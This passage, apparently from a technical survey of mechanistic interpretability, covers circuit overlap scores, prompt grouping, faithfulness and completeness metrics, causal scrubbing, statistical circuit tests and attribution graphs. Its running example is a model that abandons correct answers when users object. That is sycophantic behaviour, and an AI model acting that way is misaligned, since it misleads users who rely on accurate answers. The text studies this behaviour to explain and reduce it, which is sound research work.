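Circuit size also affects the overlap. For sentence similarity in Qwen2.5-7B, the overlap between the original circuit and the one with new labels was 18% with 50 edges and 42% with 200. Overlap also depends on whether edges or components are compared. At 100 edges, changing the labels left an average overlap of 42% for edges but 58% for components, since the same heads and MLP layers can be connected differently. Franco and colleagues compared circuits by their components, by their edges, and by their edges together with the direction each signal uses. The groups were most distinct in the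 last, most detailed comparison, so a study that compared only components might have missed the split between the two name orders.

Finally, the same prompts fell into different groups in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, so a result about one model can't establish what another does. A fair comparison of single-prompt and averaged searches would run both on the same prompts in the same model, at several circuit sizes.

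### How an overlap score can mislead

In July 2026, Sheng and Fu showed that such scores depend strongly on details that reports often omit. They used the same index to compare versions of a model rather than prompts. Their models predicted the next step in short formal proofs. One was dense, and the other was trained with 75% of its weights kept at zero.

For each model, Sheng and Fu listed the ten attention heads with the most connections in the circuit. The two lists had an average index of 0.67, but this is weak evidence of a shared circuit because the program's tie-breaking inflated it. Many heads had the same number of connections, and the program took tied heads in a fixed order, so it tended to pick the same ones for both models. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the index fell to 0.03, although the circuits and scores hadn't changed. If, say, 30 heads were tied for all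 ten places, a fixed order would give identical lists, while random choices would give an index of about 0.2.

A high index can also be close to chance. Two extractions of the circuit from the same sparse model gave an index of 0.78 to 0.80 for groups of connections, but random selections of the same size reached 0.75 to 0.77. Between the dense and the sparse model, the index for these groups was 0.16, nearly the same as its random baseline.

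The index in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* doesn't have this problem, since two random selections of 5% of the edges would have an index of only about 0.03. But it is a poor guide to whether circuits can replace each other. The median was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way and 0.45 for pairs that transferred neither way. For circuits of equal size, this means that pairs that transferred both ways shared about 70% of their edges, and pairs that transferred neither way shared about 62%. The index counts every edge equally, but losing a few essential edges may be enough to break a circuit.

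Changing the method can reduce the overlap a lot, even when the prompts and model stay the same. Feldhus and colleagues repeated their search with another rule for computing the gradients. With 200 edges, the circuits from the two methods had an average index of 42%, compared with 48% between circuits for the original prompts and those with new labels. An overlap of 42% between two wordings would therefore be hard to interpret without knowing how much overlap the same method finds between different samples of one wording, how much it finds between unrelated tasks, and how much would occur by chance.

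### Grouping prompts before the search

If a dataset may contain several mechanisms, it makes sense to separate them before averaging. The data-driven study does this in five steps:

1. Compute the attribution score of every edge on every prompt, as in an ordinary search, but do not average the scores yet.
2. For each prompt, find the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total absolute score. Record a 1 for each of these edges and a 0 for all the others.
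3. Compress this list, which has about ten thousand entries for GPT-2 small and a million for Llama, into 20 numbers that preserve as much of the variation between prompts as possible.
4. Sort the prompts into $K$ groups with k-means, an algorithm that places $K$ centers and assigns each prompt to the nearest one.
5. Run the usual circuit search separately on each group.

In the example with heads A, B and C, prompts in one family would have a 1 for A and C, and prompts in the other would have a 1 for B and C, so the algorithm could separate the two families. But the second step discards the sign of each score. If the families differed only in whether C helps or hurts the behavior, their patterns would be identical and the algorithm would group them together. Keeping the signs would avoid this.

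Grouping worked well on mixtures of different tasks. The researchers grouped a mix of indirect object identification and sequence completion prompts in GPT-2 small and got seven groups, each containing prompts from only one task. The resulting circuits were faithful on their own task and had almost no effect on the other. As a control, the researchers split the prompts into random groups. Those circuits worked on both tasks, so splitting the data did not by itself cause the separation.

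Within a single task the results were weaker. For the seven pairs of variants whose circuits did not transfer in either direction, grouping prompts by attribution pattern mostly separated the two variants. It placed 100% of prompts with their own variant for indirect object identification and 87% to 99% for entity binding, compared with 50% for random groups. Circuits from these groups showed a clear division between the variants in four of the seven pairs and a weaker one in a fifth, while circuits from random groups showed a division in two of the seven. For the other 129 pairs, grouping by attribution pattern was not consistently better than grouping at random.

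The algorithm also didn't find the number of groups within a task. The automatic criterion for choosing $K$ produced too many groups, so the researchers set $K$ to the number of variants they had written. In real use nobody knows this number, and k-means returns $K$ groups even if the prompts vary gradually, without boundaries.

If a researcher ran the algorithm on objections, it might separate appeals to experts from simple doubts. It might also separate history questions from arithmetic, since the rates that Islam and colleagues measured varied more between questions than between wordings. The researcher could keep the question from dominating the grouping by using the same questions with every objection and subtracting each question's average pattern before grouping. The groups could still reflect surface wording, because edges near the input respond to particular words. *Data-driven Circuit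 Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* therefore treats the groups as mechanistic hypotheses that need testing.

### What should a circuit explain?

Franco and colleagues propose to explain prompt families instead of whole tasks. For each family they choose a representative circuit, the one with the smallest average distance from the others in the family. Unlike an averaged circuit, it comes from a real prompt, so the model used all its edges together. But it may contain a few edges that matter only for that prompt. A representative circuit is also useful only if there are few families and the members of each are alike. This was the case in GPT-2 small, but much less so in Gemma.

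Wu and colleagues are more pessimistic because people can express a task in an unlimited number of templates, and the model may use a different circuit for each. A complete circuit for the task may therefore be impossible to find, and changing a known circuit may have unexpected effects on a new template. In one example, they patched in a circuit from one prompt to encourage plural verbs on another, but the model favored singular ones.

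Even if a behavior has unlimited templates, it may use only a few circuits. In GPT-2 small, the fifteen wordings and two name orders produced two main families, and the agreement templates also formed two groups. If most new templates fall into known families, a short list of circuits may cover nearly everything users write. The rule of three gives an estimate of how complete the list is. If a researcher draws 60 templates independently from the intended distribution and all of them fit a known family, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of templates in that distribution don't. No sample can prove a circuit complete for every possible wording, as Wu and colleagues argue, but most uses of a circuit don't require that proof, although someone who needs to rule out rare failures might.

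Models could perhaps learn to use one circuit for each task. Wu and colleagues argue that this would be better because a model with a separate procedure for each template stores more than it needs to. They examined models that other researchers had trained with most weights at zero, which makes circuits smaller and might force templates to share them. On two small coding tasks, one about quotation marks and one about "else" and "elif", the sparse models still used different circuits for different templates. The overlap between templates increased with sparsity, but the overlap between the two tasks increased about as much as the overlap between templates of the quotation-mark task. The models may have reused their few remaining components for everything, so these results don't show that sparse training merges the procedures.

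Prompts can also share part of a mechanism. Feldhus and colleagues asked for the same grammar judgment as a rating from 1 to 5 and as a yes or no. Of the 17 attention heads they analyzed in Gemma-3-12B, three belonged to both circuits, nine only to the rating circuit, and five only to the yes-or-no circuit. To test whether the shared components carry the judgment, they copied those components' activations from a prompt with a high rating into a prompt that asked for a category and had a negative answer. The answer became positive in at least 99% of cases on four of the five tasks in Qwen2.5-7B, but in less than 1% on entailment in Gemma-3-27B. Counting mechanisms would not capture this kind of arrangement, in which all prompts share an early part and later parts depend on the requested format.

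### Can the circuit define the task?

Wu and colleagues also suggest defining a task as the collection of prompts that engage the same circuit. The task's boundaries would then depend on the model instead of on human judgments about which prompts are equivalent. But this definition may be circular. If a task is whatever one circuit does, then "the model performs this task with one circuit" is true by definition, and no experiment could contradict it.

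The definition also depends on people to specify a behavior before circuits can divide it into parts. CEAP needs a clean prompt, a corrupted prompt and a score before it can rank any edges. For subject-verb agreement, people chose to compare singular with plural verbs. A different score or corrupted prompt could give a different circuit for the same sentence, and so place the sentence in a different task.

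The answer also depends on how similar two circuits must be to count as the same. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, studied addition in Gemma-2 2B, using 64 kinds of problems that differ in how many digits the two numbers have. Sun scored the importance of every edge for each kind of problem, then measured the rank correlation between the scores for each pair of kinds. If a correlation of 0.4 is enough to count as the same circuit, all 64 kinds form one family. At 0.6 there are about five families, and near 1 almost every kind is its own family. Under the definition, Gemma would therefore perform one addition task, about five, or nearly 64, depending on the threshold.

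Even a fixed threshold may not divide prompts into separate tasks. In the entity binding experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, circuits for neighboring positions in the list had a Jaccard index of 0.60 to 0.76, but those for the first and eighth positions had an index of 0.41. With a threshold of 0.6, each position counts as sharing a circuit with the next, but the first and eighth don't share one. So either the first and eighth positions belong to the same task despite having different circuits, or a task boundary has to separate two neighbors that share a circuit.

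The definition becomes informative if the families predict something that wasn't used to define them. In Sun, the circuits for problems with a longer first number differed from those for problems with a longer second number, although addition gives the same result in either order. A model with one general procedure should do equally well on both, but Gemma's accuracy sometimes changed by more than 20 percentage points when the lengths were swapped. Accuracy wasn't used to form the families, so this independently supports the division, though it doesn't prove that the different circuits caused the errors.

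Name order in GPT-2 small also allows such a prediction. A researcher can write a new sentence, predict its family from the order of the names without looking inside the model, and then check the prediction against the circuit the model uses. Nobody has found a comparable rule for Gemma's groups, so calling each group a task would only rename the output of the grouping algorithm.

Suppose the model that drops correct answers appears to have two families of prompts, simple doubts and appeals to experts. The division is useful if a rule based on the text can assign new objections to the right family, and if disabling a head from one family's circuit protects correct answers in that family but not in the other. If both conditions hold, the researcher needs two explanations, and if neither holds, the families probably depend on the method or the threshold. The behavior rate can still cover both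 kinds of objection, because losing a correct answer affects the user in the same way whichever circuit caused it.

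## How is an explanation tested against the whole set of prompts?

A researcher who has found a circuit for a behavior, or one circuit for each prompt family, still has to check that it accounts for what the model does across the prompt distribution. The usual measure is faithfulness, which for one contrastive pair is

$$\Phi = \frac{Q_C}{Q_G}$$

where $Q_G$ is the full model's difference in score between the clean and the corrupted prompt, and $Q_C$ is the difference that remains when only the circuit responds to the clean prompt.

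### The order of averaging

With more than one pair, the researcher can average the ratios or divide the sums. Suppose there are two pairs:

| | Full model | Circuit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | 4.0 | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| Second pair | 0.1 | 0.3 | 3.0 |

The mean of the ratios is 1.95, as if the circuit nearly doubled the behavior. The ratio of the sums is 3.9/4.1, or 0.95, as if the circuit reproduced the behavior almost perfectly. The ratio of the sums is also the mean of the two ratios weighted by $Q_G$, which gives the first pair 98% of the weight.

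Wu and colleagues recommend the ratio of the sums. They consider it fair because a search that averages attribution scores looks for the circuit behind the summed behavior. The ratio also keeps pairs with a tiny $Q_G$ from dominating the result. However, errors in opposite directions cancel. If the full model's effects on two pairs are 4 and 4 and the circuit's are 8 and 0, the ratio is 1, although the circuit is badly wrong on both pairs. Adding up the absolute gaps avoids this. In the table, the gaps of 0.4 and 0.2 add up to 15% of the total effect, compared with 5% after cancellation.

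The best-known result in this literature depends on the order of averaging. Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit for indirect object identification achieves 87% of GPT-2 small's performance. They averaged the logit differences over all the prompts, then divided the circuit's average by the full model's. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, computed a percentage for each sentence and then averaged the percentages, which gave substantially higher figures.

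### Why some prompts have extreme scores

Miller and colleagues found that the circuit recovered tens of thousands of percent of the model's logit difference on a few sentences. Across the middle half of the sentences, the percentage recovered varied by up to 50 percentage points. They concluded that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts, and urged researchers to report the worst case along with the average.

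Wu and colleagues consider this spread largely harmless. A circuit averaged over many prompts can fit some of them poorly, so they first removed this possible cause. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, they found a separate circuit of about 826 edges for each prompt. The scores still varied greatly. They measured unfaithfulness, $|1-\Phi|$, which is 0 for a perfect circuit. Most prompts from one template had low values, but one scored about 20.

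The extreme values occurred mainly where $Q_G$ was close to 0. If $Q_G$ is 0.005, a gap of 0.1 between the circuit and the model gives an unfaithfulness of 20. The absolute gap tended to be smaller on these prompts, so the circuit's output was not far from the model's. This pattern generally held for three tasks in two small models, with some exceptions, mostly on the date-range task.

A circuit can also score well on a single prompt by accident. On the prompt with the extreme value, a circuit of 31 edges had an unfaithfulness of 0.27, while a larger circuit had an unfaithfulness of about 80. Wu and colleagues explain that a poor circuit can happen to match the model's output on one input while computing something quite different in general. Such a coincidence is much less likely across a set of varied prompts.

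Small denominators convincingly explain the scores in the tens of thousands of percent. They less convincingly explain the 50-point range across the middle half of the sentences, because GPT-2 small's logit difference averages about 3.56 there and is rarely close to 0. Wu and colleagues also tested circuits found by their own search method, whereas Miller and colleagues tested the circuit that Wang and colleagues had assembled by hand.

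A small gap can also matter when the model is nearly undecided. If the logit difference is 0.1 in the full model and −0.1 in the circuit, they differ by only 0.2 but choose different names. This barely changes the mean logit difference, but it does change the behavior rate. A report should therefore include the share of prompts on which the circuit and the model make the same choice. The absolute gap is a better measure of the worst case than the ratio, because the ratio would mostly pick out the prompts with the smallest $Q_G$.

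### What replaces the rest of the model

The other warning from Miller and colleagues concerns medians and averages, so small denominators don't explain it. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as heads with specific connections between them, but they measured faithfulness by replacing the outputs of whole heads outside the circuit. This left all connections between circuit heads intact, including those that weren't part of the circuit. When Miller and colleagues removed those extra connections too, the median score was well over 100%, meaning that the isolated circuit favored the right name over the wrong one by a larger margin than the full model does.

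Smaller changes also affected the score. Replacing head outputs with activations from single sentences instead of averages lowered it, as did ignoring the token positions that the circuit specifies. The circuit scored higher on sentences with the recipient's name second than on those with it first. The seven earlier studies that Miller and colleagues reviewed each used a different combination of such settings.

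Miller and colleagues traced one cause in a tiny model that other researchers had compiled from a known program. At every position, the model outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One of its edges carries only information about token positions, which is the same for every input. Replacing this edge's activations with those from another input changes nothing, so the edge seems unnecessary. Replacing them with zeros removes the position information, and the model fails. They conclude that a set of prompts alone doesn't determine the correct circuit, because the choice of replacement determines whether supplying the constant information is part of the task. They recommend testing a circuit in the form in which it was proposed, edge by edge if it consists of edges.

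### Completeness and minimality

Suppose a model contains two separate circuits that do the same job, and either is enough. A researcher who finds only one of them will measure perfect faithfulness and miss half of the explanation. Wang and colleagues therefore added a second criterion, completeness. Let $F$ be the mean logit difference over the prompt distribution, $M$ the model and $C$ the circuit. For every subset $K$ of the circuit,

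$$\left|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)\right|$$

should be small, where $\setminus K$ means that the components in $K$ have been knocked out. The circuit then resembles the model even after both suffer the same damage. In the example, knocking out the circuit that the researcher found leaves nothing of $C$, while the model still works because of the second circuit.

The backup heads in GPT-2 small provide redundancy of this kind. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the main copying heads, the logit difference fell by only 5%, so they added eight backup heads to the circuit. A simpler circuit without them matched the model's mean logit difference more closely, with a gap of 0.1 instead of 0.46, but knocking out random groups of heads showed that the simpler circuit was incomplete.

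A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets and whole groups of similar heads, and the full circuit did well on both. They then searched for damaging subsets by adding one component at a time. Some had a gap of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference, so the circuit is far from complete by this strictest version of the test.

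The third criterion, minimality, tests whether the circuit has unnecessary parts. For each head, there must be some set of other heads whose removal makes this head affect the logit difference. Every head in the circuit passed, with an effect of at least 1% of the original logit difference.

All of these criteria use an average over fifteen templates. If knocking out a head lowers the logit difference by 0.6 on one template and has no effect on the other fourteen, its average effect is 0.04, or 1.1% of the total. A head with an effect of 0.04 on every template would have the same average. To distinguish them, a researcher has to compute the criteria separately for each template. Doing so also shows whether a circuit that is complete on average is incomplete for some wordings.

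### Testing what the components do

A circuit can contain the right heads even if the researcher has misunderstood what each one does. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022, introduced a method for testing explanations of what the parts of a model do. The researcher writes the explanation as a small diagram of computations and matches each step to a part of the model. If the explanation is right, activations that it treats as equivalent should be interchangeable.

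Take the hypothesis that the S-Inhibition heads pass on the position of the repeated name and nothing else that matters. The test works backward from the output:

1. Choose a sentence at random, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". The repeated name is the second of the two.
2. Replace the output of the S-Inhibition heads with their output on another random sentence in which the second name repeats, whatever the names are.
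3. Do the same for every other component that the hypothesis describes, each time choosing a sentence that agrees with the original on the property the component is supposed to represent. Continue back to the input text.
4. For components that the hypothesis calls irrelevant, use activations from any sentence at all.
5. Average the resulting score over many sentences and compare it with the model's normal average.

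If the score falls, the hypothesis is incomplete. Here it would probably fall somewhat, because Wang and colleagues found that the S-Inhibition heads also carry information about which name repeats.

Researchers who call a component unimportant usually mean that it carries no information relevant to the task, not that the model would work equally well without it. Redwood Research therefore prefers to replace a component's activation with one from another prompt rather than with zeros or an average. A random activation from the dataset removes the information while keeping the values typical for that component.

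The method can only detect what varies in the dataset. If the recipient's name came first in every sentence, every replacement would carry the right position, and the false hypothesis that the S-Inhibition heads carry nothing important would pass. Proportions in the dataset also matter. If 95% of the objections in a set are simple doubts, most replacements come from other simple doubts, and an explanation that is wrong about appeals to experts will barely change the average. Redwood Research acknowledges that the method can't rule out every incorrect hypothesis even on a good dataset.

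### Statistical tests of a circuit

The methods so far score a circuit but give no rule for deciding when it fails. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned similar criteria into statistical tests and applied them to six published circuits. The two circuits from models that implement a known program passed every test, and the table shows the other four. The induction circuit continues repeated sequences, and the docstring circuit completes the documentation of Python functions.

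| Test | What a circuit must do to pass | Induction | Indirect object | Greater-Than | Docstring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Score higher than the model about as often as lower | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| Independence | Leave the rest of the model with scores unrelated to the full model's | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| Minimality | Contain no edge that matters as little as randomly added ones | pass | fail | fail | pass |

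The equivalence test counts how often the circuit does better than the model but ignores by how much. A circuit that is 0.01 below the model on every prompt fails, while one that is 3 above on half of the prompts and 3 below on the other half passes. The circuit for indirect object identification falls 13% short of the model on average, so its failure is unsurprising and doesn't make it useless. Shi and colleagues describe the published circuits as far from random, although they could remove 20% of the edges from two of the circuits with little effect.

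The independence test has a different weakness. Suppose components outside the circuit make GPT-2 small give the name "Mary" a higher score regardless of context. Sentences whose answer is "Mary" then score higher both in the full model and in the model with the circuit removed. The test detects a connection between the two scores even if the remaining components do nothing to identify indirect objects. Balancing the names so that each pair appears in both roles doesn't remove the connection, because the scores still rise and fall together from prompt to prompt. Comparing scores only among sentences with the same answer would help.

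The minimality test averages the absolute change on each prompt, so an edge that helps on some prompts and hurts on others still counts as important, an advantage over comparing mean logit differences. This partly explains how the same circuit can pass one minimality test and fail another. Wang and colleagues tested heads after choosing what else to knock out, while Shi and colleagues tested single edges against a random baseline.

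The equivalence and independence tests assume that the circuit is good and reject it only if the data provide enough evidence against it. A circuit can therefore pass more easily when the set of prompts is small. The tests also treat prompts as independent draws from the dataset, so 1,000 fillings of fifteen templates can make a result look much more certain than it is, as with the behavior rates earlier. A pass is the strongest evidence for a circuit when the set is large and varied enough to have exposed a bad one.

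### A sequence of tests

These methods don't show whether the explanation works beyond the prompts that produced it. A researcher can find out by running a series of increasingly demanding tests, provided they fix the explanation, the prompts and the standard for passing before seeing the results.

The easiest test keeps the prompt templates and changes the names or questions in them, but a circuit can still fail it. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* used simple attribution patching in GPT-2 small to find a circuit for sentences with the recipient's name first. The circuit's faithfulness was −0.12 on test sentences of the same kind and 0.20 on sentences with the other name order. Similarly, a circuit for sentences with letters instead of names reached 0.42 on ordinary two-person sentences, while the circuit found on those sentences reached only 0.07.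 A circuit should therefore pass this test before harder ones, because success on a related task means little if the circuit fails on its own task.

**Held-out templates.** Next, the researcher tests the circuit on templates that weren't used to find it. Close paraphrases belong on the same side of the split, or some test templates will be nearly identical to ones used in the search. With fifteen templates, the researcher might use ten for the search and five for the test. Even if the five are a random sample of the intended wordings and the circuit works on all of them, the 95% upper limit on the share of templates where it fails is $1-0.05^{1/5}$, or 45%. Repeating the search with a different five held out each time uses the data better, but it tests the search method more than any single circuit. A held-out template can no longer serve as a test once the researcher has changed the explanation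 to fit it.

An explanation should be tested on prompts where the behavior should be absent, because a circuit that always pushes toward the wrong answer would look faithful on a set where the model always gives in. The corrupted prompt can't serve as this control. If the circuit runs on the corrupted prompt and all other activations also come from it, the output equals the full model's by construction. The researcher needs a third prompt. If the corrupted prompt ends with "I think that answer is short", the control could end with "I think that spelling is wrong". The circuit should keep the correct answer there whenever the full model does.

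Prompts on which the model unexpectedly fails to show the behavior are also useful for testing an explanation. The earlier work on errors showed that circuits that match nearly all of a model's correct choices can miss most of its wrong ones. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), GPT-2 small was right on only 79.7% of the indirect object prompts, compared with over 99% in the original study. The gap may come from the prompts or from a stricter score, but such a set has many more failures to explain.

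An explanation of why some objections make a model give in should also predict which new ones will. The researcher writes new wordings, uses the explanation to predict which will make the model give in, and only then measures how often each one does. Suppose the model mostly gives in on 12 of 40 wordings, and 34 of the predictions (85%) are right. Predicting "holds firm" every time would be right for 70%. Guesses that each had a 70% chance of being right would match or beat the explanation's score about 2% of the time. With 20 wordings and 17 correct predictions, also 85%, they would do so about 11% of the time, so a small set of wordings isn't enough. The explanation should also predict better than simple rules based on the text, such as the length of the objection.

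For example, Wang and colleagues repeated both names in some sentences to confuse GPT-2 small. The model made more errors, as they predicted, and the mean logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23. But their explanation has a gap. If repetition were the only cue, the model should have had no preference between the names, yet it still chose the right one in 77% of cases. Wang and colleagues say that they don't fully understand what happens in these sentences, where the S-Inhibition heads also attend to the extra mention of the recipient.

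The last test uses the explanation to change the behavior rate on new wordings. For comparison, the researcher knocks out the same number of random heads in the same layers. The researcher also has to check that the replies are still readable, because a garbled reply doesn't count as giving in and would lower the rate.

An intervention can lower the rate at which a model drops correct answers after an objection by making it ignore users altogether. Suppose it reduces that rate from 30% to 10%, but also reduces the share of wrong answers that the model corrects from 60% to 25%. Accuracy after the objection rises from 68% to 77% if 80% of the first answers are right, but falls from 65% to 57.5% if only half are. A report therefore needs to include both rates and the accuracy before the objection. Tests on unrelated tasks can show whether the intervention damaged anything else.

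### A patch that failed on another prompt

An intervention can also fail when a researcher moves it to another prompt. Wu and colleagues tried to encourage plural verbs this way and got singular ones. They had found separate circuits in GPT-2 small for two prompts that test subject-verb agreement, "The senators like to watch television shows and" and one that began "The teachers the parent". The circuits had 712 and 754 edges but overlapped little, with a Jaccard index of 0.13.

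They scored each prompt by the probability of the intended verbs minus the probability of the opposite verbs. On the second prompt, the full model scored 0.120, the prompt's own circuit scored 0.072, and the first prompt's circuit scored −0.224. The transfer mostly worked in the other direction. On the first prompt, the full model scored 0.353 and the second prompt's circuit scored 0.257.

Wu and colleagues describe the patch as favoring plural verbs, but the clean version of the second prompt, as printed, needs a singular verb, so plural and singular may be switched. Either way, the model preferred the unintended verbs. They also say that the patch pushed the model in the wrong direction, but they don't give the score for the corrupted prompt, which is where the patch starts. That score was probably already negative. If it was −0.25, for example, the patch moved the model slightly in the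 right direction but was too weak. The result clearly shows that the circuit failed to transfer, but not that it had the opposite of its intended effect.

Failures of this kind have practical consequences. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which edits to a model's knowledge stopped working when the question was paraphrased. Wu and colleagues suggest checking how similar the circuits are across templates before trusting an intervention on a new template.

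### Stating the scope of a claim

Joshi and colleagues argue that researchers should say exactly which quantity they estimated, which interventions the result covers and which alternative explanations the evidence can't exclude. For example, if the recipient's name comes first in every sentence, the evidence can't distinguish "picks the name that occurs once" from "picks the first name", so researchers should report both as possible explanations.

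Evidence for an explanation comes in three levels. The first is correlation, as when a researcher can predict refusals from a layer's activations. The second is an effect under the tested conditions, which the researcher shows by changing the activations and finding that the model refuses more or less often. Neither result shows that the researcher has found the only refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold for new attempts to get around refusals. The third and highest level concerns what would have happened on one particular prompt if an activation had been different. This is easier to study in a model than in a patient, because the researcher can rerun the same prompt with the change, but the answer still depends on what else stays fixed.

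In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that readers could take roughly half of the claims to mean more than the evidence supports. A common pattern was generalizing from a single set of prompts. The figure depends on how they interpreted verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers use loosely, and they present it as a count of possible overstatements, not false findings.

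Sometimes a researcher can calculate how a result carries over to another prompt distribution. Suppose that knocking out a head lowers the rate of giving in by 20 percentage points after simple doubts and has no effect after appeals to experts. With equal numbers of each, the average effect is 10 points. If 90% of real users' objections are simple doubts, the expected effect is

$$0.9 \times 20 + 0.1 \times 0 = 18$$

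points. This works only if the effect within each group stays the same among real users and the test included every group that matters. A new kind of objection, such as a threat to stop using the product, has no measured effect to put into the formula. Joshi and colleagues list it as an open question whether conditions like these can predict, before anyone edits a model, which prompts the edit will work on.

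Extending a claim to other models requires separate evidence. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) compared attention heads that attend to the previous token in four sizes of Pythia model, each trained from nine random starting points. These heads consistently appeared after roughly two billion tokens of training, but their positions in the network varied more. It is therefore safer to claim that Pythia models develop such a head than to claim that the head is in layer 3. Trott measured only where the heads attend, which doesn't establish what function they serve.

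In the running example, a claim with a clear scope could read as follows (the numbers are invented): "We tested this version of the model on trivia questions it had first answered correctly, using 20 new wordings of a simple doubt and always taking the most probable token. When we replaced the outputs of these four heads with the outputs they produce after a neutral remark, the rate of giving in fell from 30% to 12%. We saw no clear change for appeals to experts. With the replacement, the model also corrected 45% of its wrong answers, down from 60%." Someone who wants to apply the result to medical questions, or to users who cite their professor, can see what they would have to test first.

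## When is a single prompt the right thing to explain?

A company investigating a complaint about its model usually has one conversation to work from rather than a prompt distribution. For example, the model may have given a correct answer, then switched to a wrong one when the user objected. The company has good reasons to start by explaining that conversation alone.

One transcript can refute the claim that the model never gives in, but a thousand conversations in which it holds firm can only put an upper limit on how often it does. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) apply the same reasoning to mechanisms in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They describe their examples from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, as "existence proofs" that a mechanism operates in a particular context.

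An average explanation can also be wrong about a particular prompt. In the earlier example with two prompt families, the averages made it look as if heads A and B worked together, but they didn't on any prompt. *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2026) gives the example of a medical system that decides whether a patient should have surgery. The clinicians need to know whether the decision about this patient relied on an irrelevant detail, and an explanation of how the model usually handles such questions may not show this.

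Rare failures almost disappear in an average. Suppose a model gives in every time on one prompt in 10,000 and never on the others. The rate is 0.01%, which still means about 100 failures in a million conversations. A random sample of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing no failures. If it contains one, that prompt has a thousandth of the weight, so a circuit search that averages over the sample will probably miss whatever caused the failure.

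A single case can also suggest a hypothesis that nobody had thought to test. Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". They found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, before the second line began, although they had expected the model to choose the rhyme only at the end of the second line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". They found features for planned words in about half of the poems they investigated. Measuring how often Haiku rhymes correctly would not have given them a reason to look at the line break.

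### How attribution graphs trace one prompt

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the method behind these results. It produces an attribution graph, which shows how features influence each other and the output on one prompt. The method has five steps:

1. Train a network called a cross-layer transcoder to imitate the outputs of the model's MLP layers using features, only a few of which are active at a time. The one for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at each token on average.
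2. Run the original model on the prompt. Wherever the transcoder's output differs from that of the real MLP layers, add the difference back as a fixed error term. Also fix the attention patterns, which determine how much each position reads from the others, and the scaling factors that the model uses to normalize its activations. The resulting "local replacement model" gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt.
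3. Compute the edges between features. The edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is $A_{s \to t} = a_s\,w_{s \to t}$, where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection on this prompt. The edges into a feature add up to its total input.
4. Remove the features and edges with little influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and reduces the share of behavior explained by 20%.
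5. Group features with related meanings by hand, then change the activations of these groups in the original model and see whether the effects match the graph.

For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph led from features for Dallas to features for Texas and then to "Austin". There was also a direct path from Dallas to "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues tested the intermediate step by replacing the Texas features with California features, which they had found by using Oakland instead of Dallas in the same prompt. The model then answered "Sacramento".

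The researchers needed a second prompt for this test and for their study of invented answers. A graph shows only active features by default, but a model may invent an answer because its "can't answer" features are inactive. To find these features, they compared prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about a fictional Michael Batkin.

### How far does a graph generalize?

Lindsey and colleagues report satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they describe their published examples as a biased sample. They suspect that similar mechanisms operate beyond these examples but say they cannot guarantee it.

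The error terms guarantee that the local replacement model matches the original model exactly on the original prompt, so the match is not evidence about other prompts. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that these terms are specific to one input, so the match holds only there. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function near one point and diverges farther away. When they disturbed both models in the same way, the effects were similar one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew over further layers. Without error terms or fixed attention, the replacement model built with their largest transcoder for a small 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts.

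*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) gives another reason for caution. Transcoders reproduced the output of the MLP layers about as well as sparse versions of the model's own neurons did, but the whole model worked clearly worse when transcoders replaced those layers than when the sparse neurons did.

Features can also be too specific to show what two prompts have in common. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all twelve. The graphs for two prompts can therefore share few features even if the model does much the same thing on both. For this reason, Lindsey and colleagues treat the generalization they detect as a lower bound.

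The fixed attention patterns are a problem for the running example. When Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II with "B", the graph traced the answer to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)" but didn't show how the model had selected that option. If a model gives in by naming a different letter, its graph could be equally uninformative.

Ameisen and colleagues widened their explanation most clearly for addition. They started with 36 + 59 and then examined the features on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. At first, they thought one feature represented sums ending in 5, but it actually responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. Both descriptions fit 36 + 59, so telling them apart requires a sum such as 37 + 58, which ends in 5 but includes no number ending in 6 or 9.

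### Circuits for single questions

Wu and Barez look for circuits in the original model instead of a replacement. They call a circuit for one prompt a query circuit. To score it, they start from the faithfulness ratio $\Phi$ and limit the result to between 0 and 1:

$$\text{NDF} = 1 - \min\left(\left|1-\Phi\right|,\ 1\right)$$

Normalized deviation faithfulness (NDF) is 1 when a circuit matches the model exactly and 0 when it is off by at least the full difference between the clean and corrupted prompts. Overshooting counts as much as undershooting, so ratios of 0.6 and 1.4 both give an NDF of 0.6.

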